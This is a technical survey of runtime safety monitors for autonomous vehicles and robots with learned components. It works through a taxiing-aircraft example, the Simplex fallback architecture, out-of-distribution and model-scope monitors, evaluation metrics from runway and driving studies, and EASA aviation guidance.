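# Runtime safety monitors for robots and vehicles with learned perception, dynamics models and controllers

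## The control loop, its learned parts and the job of a monitor

A runtime monitor is a process that checks whether a robot or vehicle can still be trusted while it operates. Aircraft and factory equipment have had such monitors for decades. Monitoring became harder when engineers began to use trained models, mostly neural networks, to interpret camera images, predict motion and steer. Nobody specifies in advance which inputs a trained model will handle correctly, and a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field, that checks made before deployment are therefore often not enough for critical systems, which also need a way to catch faults while they run.

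All these machines run in a loop. Let x be the state of the vehicle, meaning the few numbers, such as position and heading, that determine its motion. Let u be the control command and E the surroundings, including light and weather. One turn of the loop is then:

- the world: x′ = f(x, u), where x′ is the state one short time step later
- the sensor: z = S(x, E), where z is the reading, for example a camera image
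- perception: x̂ = h(z), an estimate of the state
- the dynamics model: x̂′ = f̂(x̂, u), a prediction of the next state
- the controller: u = π(x̂)

The command changes the state, and the state determines the next reading. Because of this closed loop, an error can grow or shrink from step to step. The loop's components are perception, the dynamics model and the controller, and any of them can be a trained model.

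Recent driving research has examples of each. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trains a perception model on large collections of images and an action model by trial and error in simulated traffic, then combines the two in one planner that drives from cameras alone. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) plans with a learned dynamics model, which driving researchers usually call a world model. The software predicts the outcomes of 256 candidate trajectories eight frames ahead, which takes 0.8 seconds, and compares them with a goal. With goals 20 metres away on average, this brought the simulated car to within about 4 metres of the goal.

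Other systems merge the components. The driving policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) is a single camera-only model that trains in under a day on one eight-processor machine. A merged network may not contain the estimate x̂ as a number that an outside program can read, which leaves a monitor less to check.

### A taxiing aircraft

Much of the research on monitoring uses one small example, TaxiNet, a Boeing system that steers an aircraft by camera as it taxis along a runway. Its neural network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways offset p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ (the angle between the nose and the runway), in degrees. A short handwritten rule turns these estimates into steering, so perception is the only trained part.

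Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, describe the motion of the aircraft, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, with three equations, in which y is the distance travelled along the runway and the speed v stays at 5 m/s:

- dp/dt = v sin θ
- dy/dt = v cos θ
- dθ/dt = u

The control rule is u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂), where the hats mark the network's estimates. The tangent comes from the geometry of steering. In the version in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), the expression in brackets is the steering angle φ. An aircraft with speed v and a distance L between its front and back wheels turns at a rate of (v/L) tan φ. Here L is 5 metres and v is 5 m/s, so v/L is one.

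In *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks, this aircraft starts 5 metres off the centreline with its nose pointing 10 degrees further outward. If the estimates are right, the steering angle is −0.74 × 5 − 0.44 × 10 = −8.1 degrees, and the aircraft turns back at about 8 degrees per second. At first it still drifts outward at 5 × sin 10° = 0.87 metres per second. According to the equations, the nose is parallel to the runway after about 1.7 seconds, at an offset of nearly 5.7 metres, and the aircraft then returns to the centre.

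The effect of a wrong estimate depends on how long the error lasts. If the network misjudges a single image, the estimates from the next images correct the steering. But if every offset estimate is 2 metres too high, the aircraft settles 2 metres to one side of the centreline, because the rule stops steering only when the estimated offset is zero. A constant heading error of 5 degrees has a larger effect, leaving the aircraft 5 × 0.44/0.74, or about 3 metres, from the centreline.

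Whether 3 metres matters depends on the requirement. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) count a failure only when the offset reaches 10 metres, at which point the aircraft has left the runway. Leaving the runway is the system-level failure in this example, meaning that the system as a whole violates a safety requirement. They also computed the set of starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway, once with the real network and once with a hypothetical one that always estimates the state perfectly. From some states the aircraft leaves the runway even with perfect perception, because it starts too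 close to the edge and points the wrong way. With the real network, it also leaves the runway from additional states, mostly near the edges.

### What a monitor consists of

Any monitor has five parts. The signal is the data it reads, such as the camera image, the network's internal activity, the state estimate or the command. The monitor uses the signal to compute an anomaly score, which rises as a component's input, output or behaviour departs from a stated reference. The threshold is the highest acceptable score, and any score above it triggers the alarm. The response to the alarm may be a warning to a human operator or a switch to a fallback, a safer behaviour such as slowing to a stop.

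A crude monitor for the taxiing aircraft could use the motion equations. Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is 1 metre to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, and a tenth of a second later estimates that it is 4 metres to the right. At 5 m/s, the aircraft can travel only half a metre in that time. The signal is the pair of estimates, and the score is the gap between the second estimate and the offset that the equations predict. Here the predicted offset is 1 metre, so the score is 3 metres, and a threshold of 0.5 metres would trigger the alarm. This monitor would never detect the constant 2-metre error, because estimates that are all wrong by the same amount are consistent with one another.

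A monitor can sound an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to sound one when there is an error (a miss). Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure that follows if nobody acts. An alarm helps only if this interval is longer than the response takes. Suppose the aircraft's nose points 10 degrees outward and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second. From 5 m/s, it takes 5 seconds and 12.5 metres to stop, and it moves 2.2 metres sideways over that distance. An alarm at an offset of 9 metres comes before the failure but too late to prevent it. To be useful, the alarm must come by an offset of about 7.8 metres.

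*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a system's constraint set from its safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set contains only those states from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever, given the limits of its brakes and steering. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the wall. A monitor has to raise its alarm while the vehicle is still in the safe set.

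### Measuring a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures that apply to many kinds of monitor in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplest case, where each model output is either right or wrong, safety gain is the share of all outputs that are errors the monitor caught, residual hazard is the share that are errors it missed, and availability cost is the share that are correct outputs it rejected.

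One of their experiments shows the arithmetic. A small network sorted photographs from CIFAR10, a standard image collection, into ten classes, and the test images included some with altered brightness. The monitor used a second network, an auto-encoder, to extract features from each image, and raised an alarm when these looked unlike the training images. It scored 0.184 for safety gain, 0.140 for residual hazard and 0.304 for availability cost. Per 1,000 images:

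| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 184 (safety gain) | 140 (residual hazard) | 324 |
| Classifier right | 304 (availability cost) | 372 | 676 |
| Total | 488 | 512 | 1,000 |

The monitor caught 184 of 324 errors, a recall of 57%. It also raised an alarm on 304 of the 676 images without an error, a false-alarm rate of 45%. Nearly half of all images set off an alarm, and most of those alarms were false. One reason is that the researchers had set the threshold low enough to reject 30% of the training images.

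Another monitor took its features from the classifier itself. Its availability cost was only 0.154, but its safety gain was 0.074 and its residual hazard 0.251. It raised an alarm on 23% of the classifier's wrong answers and 23% of its right ones, so random alarms at the same rate would have done as well. None of the three measures is enough to show this on its own.

The results also depend on what counts as an error. In a second experiment, Guerin and colleagues put a pedestrian detector in a simulated car, corrupted its camera images in 53 runs, and had the car brake whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor did well when judged by the detector's mistakes in single frames, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When they scored the same monitor by collisions and by the time the car spent moving, safety gain and residual hazard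 were both 0.075, so the monitor prevented half of the accidents, but availability cost rose to 0.800. An emergency stop ended the drive, so one false alarm early in a run prevented all the driving that would have followed.

### The trusted controller behind the untrusted one

Engineers had a way to deal with unreliable controllers long before neural networks were widely used for control. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses factories where people were afraid to update the software. It describes a plant where the line manager refused a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

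The usual protection, running copies of the program on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help with upgrades. A new version installed on a minority of the computers was always outvoted, and a new version with a bug made the system fail if it was installed on a majority.

Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, pairs the new, complex controller with a simple one that engineers already trust. The two can give different commands as long as both meet the safety requirements. They compare the simple controller to an oxygen mask, which is much worse than a pressurised cabin but still keeps passengers alive. They divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (which involve damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. A trusted safety unit sits between the complex software and the rest of the plant, and can keep that software within the operational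 states. To demonstrate the design, they had a computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control program.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later put the switching rule in terms of consequences. It is often impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but it is enough to know that the state it leads to is one from which the system stays stable. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller has behind it a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. In the notation of *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the rule is:

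- if the state predicted for the next time step lies in the safe set, u_act = u_des
- otherwise, u_act = u_b

Here u_des is the desired command from the complex controller, u_b is the backup's command, and u_act is the command that reaches the motors.

Runtime assurance is the broader name for designs of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues explain their major advantage: the safety argument does not depend on how the main controller works, so the controller can be a neural network or a person. In May 2016, for example, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

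The design is still widely used. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a common architecture for learning-enabled controllers. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (Nikkei Business, 2026), a report from an industry summit in September, describes a related NVIDIA design for cars. A conventional driving program and a learned one each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one.

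Trained perception strains this arrangement because the switching rule takes the state x as its input. Sha and colleagues stated in 1995 that they assumed the state of the plant to be observable, which is reasonable in a factory with a sensor on every valve. The taxiing aircraft has only the estimate x̂, which comes from the network whose errors are the concern. Suppose the aircraft is 8.5 metres off the centreline with its nose 10 degrees outward, but the network puts it at 2 metres with its nose 5 degrees inward. The predicted next state looks safe, so the switch lets the command through. That command turns the aircraft slightly further outward, and in less than two seconds it is off the runway. A backup controller that steered by the same estimate would not save it either.

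The example is invented, but Chakraborty and Bansal found the same pattern when they mapped the network's errors. The largest errors occurred where the aircraft was near the edge of the runway and pointed away from the centre, because little of the runway then remains in the picture. A takeover is most urgent in those states. The prediction step has a similar weakness. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a motion model is invalid once the real vehicle deviates significantly from the model. This warning matters more when the dynamics model is learned.

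Ferreira and colleagues explain why a separate, simpler sensor for the safety check often solves only part of the problem. A laser scanner measures the distance to an obstacle reliably, but it cannot tell a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow down a little. A car that stopped for everything the laser detected would be safe but nearly unusable. When only a trained model can supply the information the safety rule needs, the monitor has to check the estimate x̂ as well as the command u.

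## What counts as an anomaly

An anomaly score depends on the reference behind it, and one camera image can be normal by one reference and anomalous by another. Monitors for robots and vehicles use four references:

- The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of written conditions under which the designers intend the system to work.
- The training distribution is the population of data from which a model's training examples came. An input unlike that population is out-of-distribution (OOD).
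- The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular model is in fact accurate enough.
- The safety of the loop's future depends on whether the whole system, starting from its present state, will keep meeting its safety requirements.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the first three with a traffic-sign reader in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may never learn it because few training images contain it. The network can also fail to learn a sign because its training settings were chosen for the best overall score. The car misreads the sign in each case, but engineers would address the first by keeping the car in Europe, the second by collecting more images, and the third by changing the training.

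### What each reference requires

A monitor can check the ODD using only the written conditions and a measurement of every quantity they mention, with nothing from the trained model. An aircraft that cannot measure fog, for example, cannot use a rule about fog. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that most such monitors apply fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify.

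An input can be outside the ODD without causing any problem. Dario and colleagues compared LARD, a collection of runway images for landing research, with their written ODD conditions, and only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) met them. A network trained on the whole collection would also be trained on the 4,344 images outside the ODD. If it finds the runway in another image from outside the ODD and the aircraft lands safely, that image is an anomaly only under the ODD definition.

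The second reference, the training distribution, requires the training data or a statistical summary of them, along with a rule for how different an input must be to count as out-of-distribution (OOD). That rule is hard to justify. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the photographs in the CIFAR10 collection step by step. The network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. The data don't determine at which step the images became OOD. If the images at factor 2 count as OOD, the network still classified about four in five of them correctly.

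Guérin and colleagues also cite evidence that even ordinary test images almost never lie within the region spanned by the training images, so strictly only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out a further difficulty with sequences of images in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. Training shuffles together images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a car usually meets one kind of weather per trip. A monitor that compared the last ten minutes of images with the whole training set could therefore detect a shift on any rainy day.

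Guérin and colleagues define the model scope exactly. In the notation of the control loop, where h is the perception model and z the sensor reading, it is

D_h = { z : h(z) = Ω(z) }

where Ω(z) is the right answer. For a model that estimates a number, such as an aircraft's offset, "equal" would become "within a stated tolerance". A monitor that knew Ω(z) would make the model unnecessary, so real monitors look for signs of error in the network's internal activity or its output. The scope also belongs to one model only. A second network trained on the same images will make different mistakes and needs its own monitor.

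The CIFAR10 network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. These images are in-distribution by any definition but outside the model scope. In the taxiing aircraft, an error like this in a single frame would do no harm.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, also judges monitors by the model's errors. It notes that training sets often contain misclassified examples, so a monitor that learns what is normal from every training image learns some errors as normal. When Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images before fitting one simple monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%. Removing the images takes almost no extra work.

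The most demanding reference is whether the control loop will stay safe, because a monitor then needs the present state, a prediction of how the vehicle and its surroundings will move, knowledge of what the controller will do, and an exact statement of the requirement. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is 9.5 metres from the centreline with its nose pointing 20 degrees outward. The day is clear, the training images cover such positions, and the network's estimate is perfectly accurate, so the conditions, the image and the network's output are all normal. But the aircraft is moving outward at 1.7 metres per second, and its steering rule turns it back at about 16 degrees per second, which is too slow to keep it on the runway. It leaves the runway in about a third of a second.

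### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each of the first three references and tested them all on runway detection for landing aircraft. A neural network draws a box around the runway in an image from the aircraft's camera, and other software can work out the aircraft's position from the box. The network was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector. They trained it on 6,410 LARD images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 LARD images of five other runways, using only images that met the ODD. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways, all generated from Google Earth.

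Their ODD requires a marked and fully visible runway, clear daylight and a position inside a "landing cone". The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway. It allows a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, up to 4 degrees of sideways deviation, and set ranges of roll, pitch and yaw. The ODD monitor checked only the cone, because the images had no weather data.

The OOD monitor measured four properties of each picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. It raised an alarm if any of them fell in the tails of the distribution for the training images, such as the outermost 1%. The model-scope monitor compared values from the network's last internal layer with those recorded during correct detections.

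The researchers counted a predicted box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. One missed runway or spurious box made the whole image an error. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The table gives the three measures as shares of all images, and the last two columns restate them as shares of the errors and of the correct outputs.

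| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD + model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
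| OOD + model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected images that the detector had got right, which made up 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues call this rate of false rejections too high for safety-critical use.

In the last two columns, the ODD monitor rejected 23% of the errors and 20% of the correct outputs, so it did little better than an alarm that goes off at random on a fifth of the images. The OOD monitor also did little better than a random alarm. Only the model-scope monitor clearly separated errors from correct outputs, rejecting errors more than twice as often as correct outputs.

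Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement one another because their gains nearly add up, but this is weak evidence. If three monitors with the same individual rates raised alarms independently of one another, they would together catch 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% actually caught. The figures show that the monitors do not all catch the same errors, but not that each one finds a particular kind of threat.

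For a second test, the researchers damaged the pictures in five ways at three levels of severity, which gave 15 altered copies of the test set. They left the recorded positions unchanged, so the ODD monitor had nothing to detect. Each group of three numbers below gives safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

| Damage | Detector errors | OOD monitor | Model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
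| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.000 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.280 / 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.769 / 0.085 |
| Fog, severe | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.213 / 0.090 |
| Defocus blur, mild | 0.246 | 0.073 / 0.173 / 0.267 | 0.055 / 0.192 / 0.082 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.326 / 0.108 |

Under mild Gaussian noise (random speckle), the OOD monitor caught every error, but it also rejected nearly every correct output. The detector was correct on 68.1% of images, and the monitor rejected almost all of these (67.9% of all images). It was detecting the noise, which was in every image, so its alarms did not show which outputs were wrong. The same behaviour seems much more sensible under severe noise, where the detector was wrong on four images in five.

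Frosted blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, had the opposite result. At medium strength it nearly doubled the detector's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor hardly reacted. It raised an alarm on 19.4% of the blurred pictures and 19.1% of the undamaged ones. An OOD monitor can detect only differences that show up in its measurements, and this monitor used four measurements.

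The model-scope monitor performed poorly on damaged images in general. Under severe noise, it caught 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network's internal values, which the damage also disturbs. Another possible reason is that the monitor examines the values behind each detected runway, so it may have nothing to examine when the detector finds no runway in the noise. Dario and colleagues recommend first filtering out clearly abnormal images with an OOD monitor, then using the model-scope monitor on the rest.

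### From unfamiliar to unsafe

Using an OOD monitor as a safety monitor relies on an inference, which often goes unstated:

1. This input is unlike the training data.
2. A model gives wrong outputs on inputs unlike its training data.
3. A wrong output makes the system violate a safety requirement.
4. Therefore the system is about to become unsafe.

When a monitor raises no alarm, it relies on familiar inputs producing correct outputs and on correct outputs keeping the system safe.

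The first premise depends on how good the measurement is, and the frosted blur shows that an obvious change can go undetected. Guérin and colleagues tested the second premise by assuming the measurement was perfect. They mixed each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with new kinds of object, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a network. With two networks, this made 54 tests. Because the researchers knew which set every image came from, they could simulate an OOD detector that never makes a mistake and count how many of the classifier's errors it would catch.

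New kinds of object are the most favourable case. A network that knows only cats and dogs cannot classify a frog correctly, so every alarm is justified. Even so, the perfect detector's median recall was below 93%, so in at least half of these tests it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. In tests with altered images and attacks, it missed more errors, and many of its alarms were false because the network had classified the unfamiliar image correctly.

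The runway figures are consistent with this. The detector was right on 78% of the images from outside the landing cone and 79% of those that the OOD monitor flagged, compared with 80% overall. Unfamiliarity, at least as these monitors measured it, was almost useless for predicting whether the output was wrong.

How researchers score monitors can also affect which one they choose. Guérin and colleagues ranked six published monitors by how well they separated familiar from unfamiliar images, then by how well they caught the model's errors, and the rankings differed. One monitor was clearly the most cautious of the six when scored on errors, but not when scored on unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score every monitor by the model's errors and include unfamiliar images in the test set.

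A learned model can also become inaccurate after training even when its inputs are familiar. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose motors slowly wear out. Its learned dynamics model receives the same states and commands as before, but the drone now responds to them differently, so the model's predictions can become dangerously inaccurate. A monitor that checks only the model's inputs cannot detect this.

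The third premise depends on where the vehicle is and what it is doing. In another example from Sinha and colleagues, the drone's vision system fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, and then a nearby tree. Only the second error is likely to end in a collision. At high speed, even a single missed frame can make an obstacle impossible to avoid. Sinha and colleagues regard estimating the model's uncertainty as a necessary first step but insufficient, because a monitor must also work out how the error will affect the decisions that follow.

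The requirement itself can change the answer. The taxiing aircraft's constant 2-metre error would leave it on the runway but break Boeing's 1.5-metre rule.

#### The cart-pole example

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, tested the inference end to end on the cart-pole, a standard exercise in control research in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright on it. The controller was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. It received the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation.

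A run counted as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole leaned less than 12 degrees and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. With θ for the pole's angle and c for the cart's position, the safety margin is

ρ = the smallest value, over the 20 steps, of min(12 − |θ|, 2.4 − |c|)

A positive margin means the system met the requirement throughout. If the pole never leans more than 5 degrees and the cart never strays more than 0.4 units, the margin is the smaller of 7 and 2.0, which is 2.0.

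Lin and colleagues then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, running 100 simulations for each setting. The controller still received the same four numbers, but their values now followed sequences that had not occurred in training. Lin and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each 20-step sequence was by estimating how likely it would be among sequences from the original settings.

The likelihood peaked at the original settings and dropped sharply at many others, even though the safety margin stayed high there. These runs were strongly anomalous under the second reference but normal under the fourth. The controller coped well on average with a heavier or lighter pole, but it did worse as gravity increased and at certain pole lengths.

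This counterexample refutes the inference as a general rule, but it is weak evidence of how often unfamiliar inputs are harmless in a real vehicle. The system is tiny, the controller received the exact state rather than a camera image, and 20 steps leave little time for a slow drift to build up. Averages over 100 runs can also hide individual failures. Lin and colleagues found that the margin predicted the number of safe steps better than the likelihood did, but this is partly because the margin and the count use the same two limits. They then built a monitor that forecasts the margin directly.

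### Rejecting the unfamiliar as a precaution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor can be useful even if unusual inputs don't always produce wrong outputs. While the vehicle is running, a program can detect an unusual input, but no one can observe whether an output is wrong. Engineers trust the model because of its test results, which apply to inputs like the test data. An alarm on an unfamiliar input therefore means that the test results don't support trusting the output, even if it is right. Dario and colleagues make a similar argument for their OOD monitor. They add that the noise and fog that make pictures abnormal are rare in practice, so a high rejection rate for such pictures is acceptable.

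The argument is sound but limited. After mild noise, the runway detector was still right two times in three, but a crew in flight could not have known which times. The ODD monitor is even simpler to justify, because a landing outside the cone is outside the conditions the designers intended the system for, even if the detector finds the runway.

The difficulty is that the same OOD monitor also rejects correct outputs on undamaged pictures. On the undamaged test set it rejected 19% of them, for a safety gain of only 0.041. Rejecting every noisy picture would by itself lose few outputs if noisy pictures made up 1% of all pictures. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs also offers no protection against errors on familiar ones. A rejection is safe only if the fallback is safe. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that reacts to an alarm by landing, with limited sensing, on a busy road. They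 suggest that a robot can reduce alarms by avoiding unfamiliar situations, for example by not flying aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data.

Precaution and the criticism by Guérin and colleagues are compatible because they concern different decisions. An operator who cannot see errors may reasonably reject unfamiliar inputs, but an engineer choosing a monitor can see the errors in labelled test data and should count them.

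European aviation guidance asks for several of these checks at once. The EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and its objectives for monitoring ask applicants to design the system so that it can:

- indicate a level of confidence in the model's output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty (objective EXP-04)
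- monitor that inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution (EXP-05)
- monitor that outputs are within the specified performance limits (EXP-06)
- monitor that outputs reach the specified level of confidence (EXP-07)

A further objective, EXP-08, asks applicants to record the results of the last three.

EXP-05 combines the first two references. For example, if every picture on a flight has a pitch angle within the permitted range of −8 to 0 degrees but close to −8, the distribution is wrong. EXP-06 and EXP-07 are closer to the model scope. None of the five requires forecasting whether the aircraft will violate a safety requirement, and none limits false alarms.

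These objectives are not yet binding. EASA describes the 2024 paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. In November 2025 it responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August. Both the specifications and the draft were still proposals in September, when EASA (2026) summarised its work for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

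## Anomaly scores for perception

The error of a perception model is x̂ − x, the estimated state minus the true state. As Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in their survey, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, a deployed robot has no ground truth to compare its estimates with. The monitor has to infer the error from the sensor reading, the network's internal activations, the network's uncertainty, or how well the estimate agrees with another source of information.

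### Scores from the sensor reading

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image z into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds an image ẑ from that list. Engineers train it on ordinary images, without labels, to make ẑ as close to z as possible. The score at runtime is the reconstruction error, averaged over the n pixels:

s(z) = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct only the kinds of images it saw in training, so it usually reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly and gives them a high anomaly score. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) applied this idea to simulated cars with a monitor called SelfOracle. Signs of trouble appeared in the images up to 60 frames, or about six seconds, before the car misbehaved. SelfOracle raised false alarms on tracks that looked different from the training tracks but that the car drove without difficulty.

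*MarMot* (2023), a later study of driving monitors, explains that SelfOracle's autoencoder learns from the same images as the driving network. Ferreira and colleagues warn that the two can still learn different features, so the autoencoder may accurately reconstruct an image that the perception model misreads.

The score can also miss small objects, because it averages the error over all pixels. Suppose an image has a million pixels, the usual squared error per pixel is 0.01, and a distant pedestrian in unfamiliar clothing covers 1,000 pixels with a squared error of 0.25 each. The score rises from 0.01 to 0.01024, a change of 2.4%, which ordinary variation between images would hide.

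A monitor that requires less computation raises an alarm when any simple property qⱼ(z) of the image, such as its brightness or contrast, falls outside its training range [lⱼ, uⱼ]. This works for a faulty camera or a dark street, but it cannot detect a change that does not affect the measured properties, such as an unfamiliar kind of object in an otherwise ordinary image.

#### A fuzzy-logic monitor

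Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, developed a more elaborate monitor of this kind, whose rules a person can read. It describes each image by eight operating conditions: the weather, the type of scene, the time of day, the brightness, a clearness score, a contrast score, and yes-or-no flags for blur and low contrast. A learning program sorts the training images into groups with similar conditions, called dataclouds, each with a typical example called a prototype. Membership is fuzzy, meaning a matter of degree. If o is the list of conditions for a new image, pₖ is the prototype of datacloud k and σₖ is its spread, the degree of membership is

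μₖ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − pₖ‖² / σₖ²)

This value equals 1 at the prototype and falls towards 0 with distance. Each datacloud has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, the detector is unreliable". The program learns the rules from images with known conditions and a record of whether the detector missed anything in each image.

The detector was YOLOv5x6, a publicly available network, and the images came from BDD100K, a collection of ordinary driving footage. The program formed ten dataclouds from 6,127 training images. Eight predicted reliable detection and two predicted misses. The prototype for one of those two was a dark city street on a clear night, and the prototype for the other was an overcast city street by day. Salvi and colleagues wrote both conditions into an operational design domain as exclusions, which they could not have done with the internal values of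 a neural network.

They then tested the monitor on the 87% of 2,626 validation images that fell inside this domain. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the same conditions and added a monitor that raised alarms at random. They scored every monitor twice, once for all missed objects and once for only the misses that would cause a collision with a car stopped ahead. Each group of three numbers gives safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

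| Monitor | All misses | Hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 / 0.194 / 0.236 | 0.0015 / 0.0023 / 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 / 0.221 / 0.206 | 0.0011 / 0.0038 / 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 / 0.442 / 0.050 | 0.0048 / 0.0009 / 0.769 |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.018 / 0.397 / 0.014 | 0 / 0.0050 / 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor rejected very few good outputs, but it caught only about 4% of all misses and none of the hazardous ones. There were only about eleven hazardous misses, so the zero is a rough figure. Small differences between rows also mean little, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the sum varies from 0.396 to 0.475 when all misses are counted.

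Salvi and colleagues conclude that the monitor can improve safety without reducing availability, but their figures support only the claim about availability. They attribute the small safety gain to the detector already being reliable in the conditions where it operates, but it still missed something in about 40% of these images. A more likely explanation is that weather and brightness predict the average error rate for a kind of scene, while whether the detector misses a particular car on a clear day depends on details that the eight conditions don't include, such as the car's size in the image and what stands in front of it.

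### Scores from inside the network

Perception networks process an image in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called features. Let φ(z) be the features of image z at a chosen layer. A monitor can compare φ(z) with the features the network produced for its training images, preferably only the images it got right.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far φ(z) lies from the average, allowing for how the features usually vary together:

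d² = (φ(z) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(z) − μ)

Here μ is the average feature list and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread of each feature and the correlations between them. Estimating both requires many more training images than features, but labels are needed only to discard the wrong predictions.

For example, two features might each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. An image with values (2, 2) would then score 4.2. An image with values (2, −2) is equally far from the mean in ordinary distance but would score 80, because the features almost never move in opposite directions.

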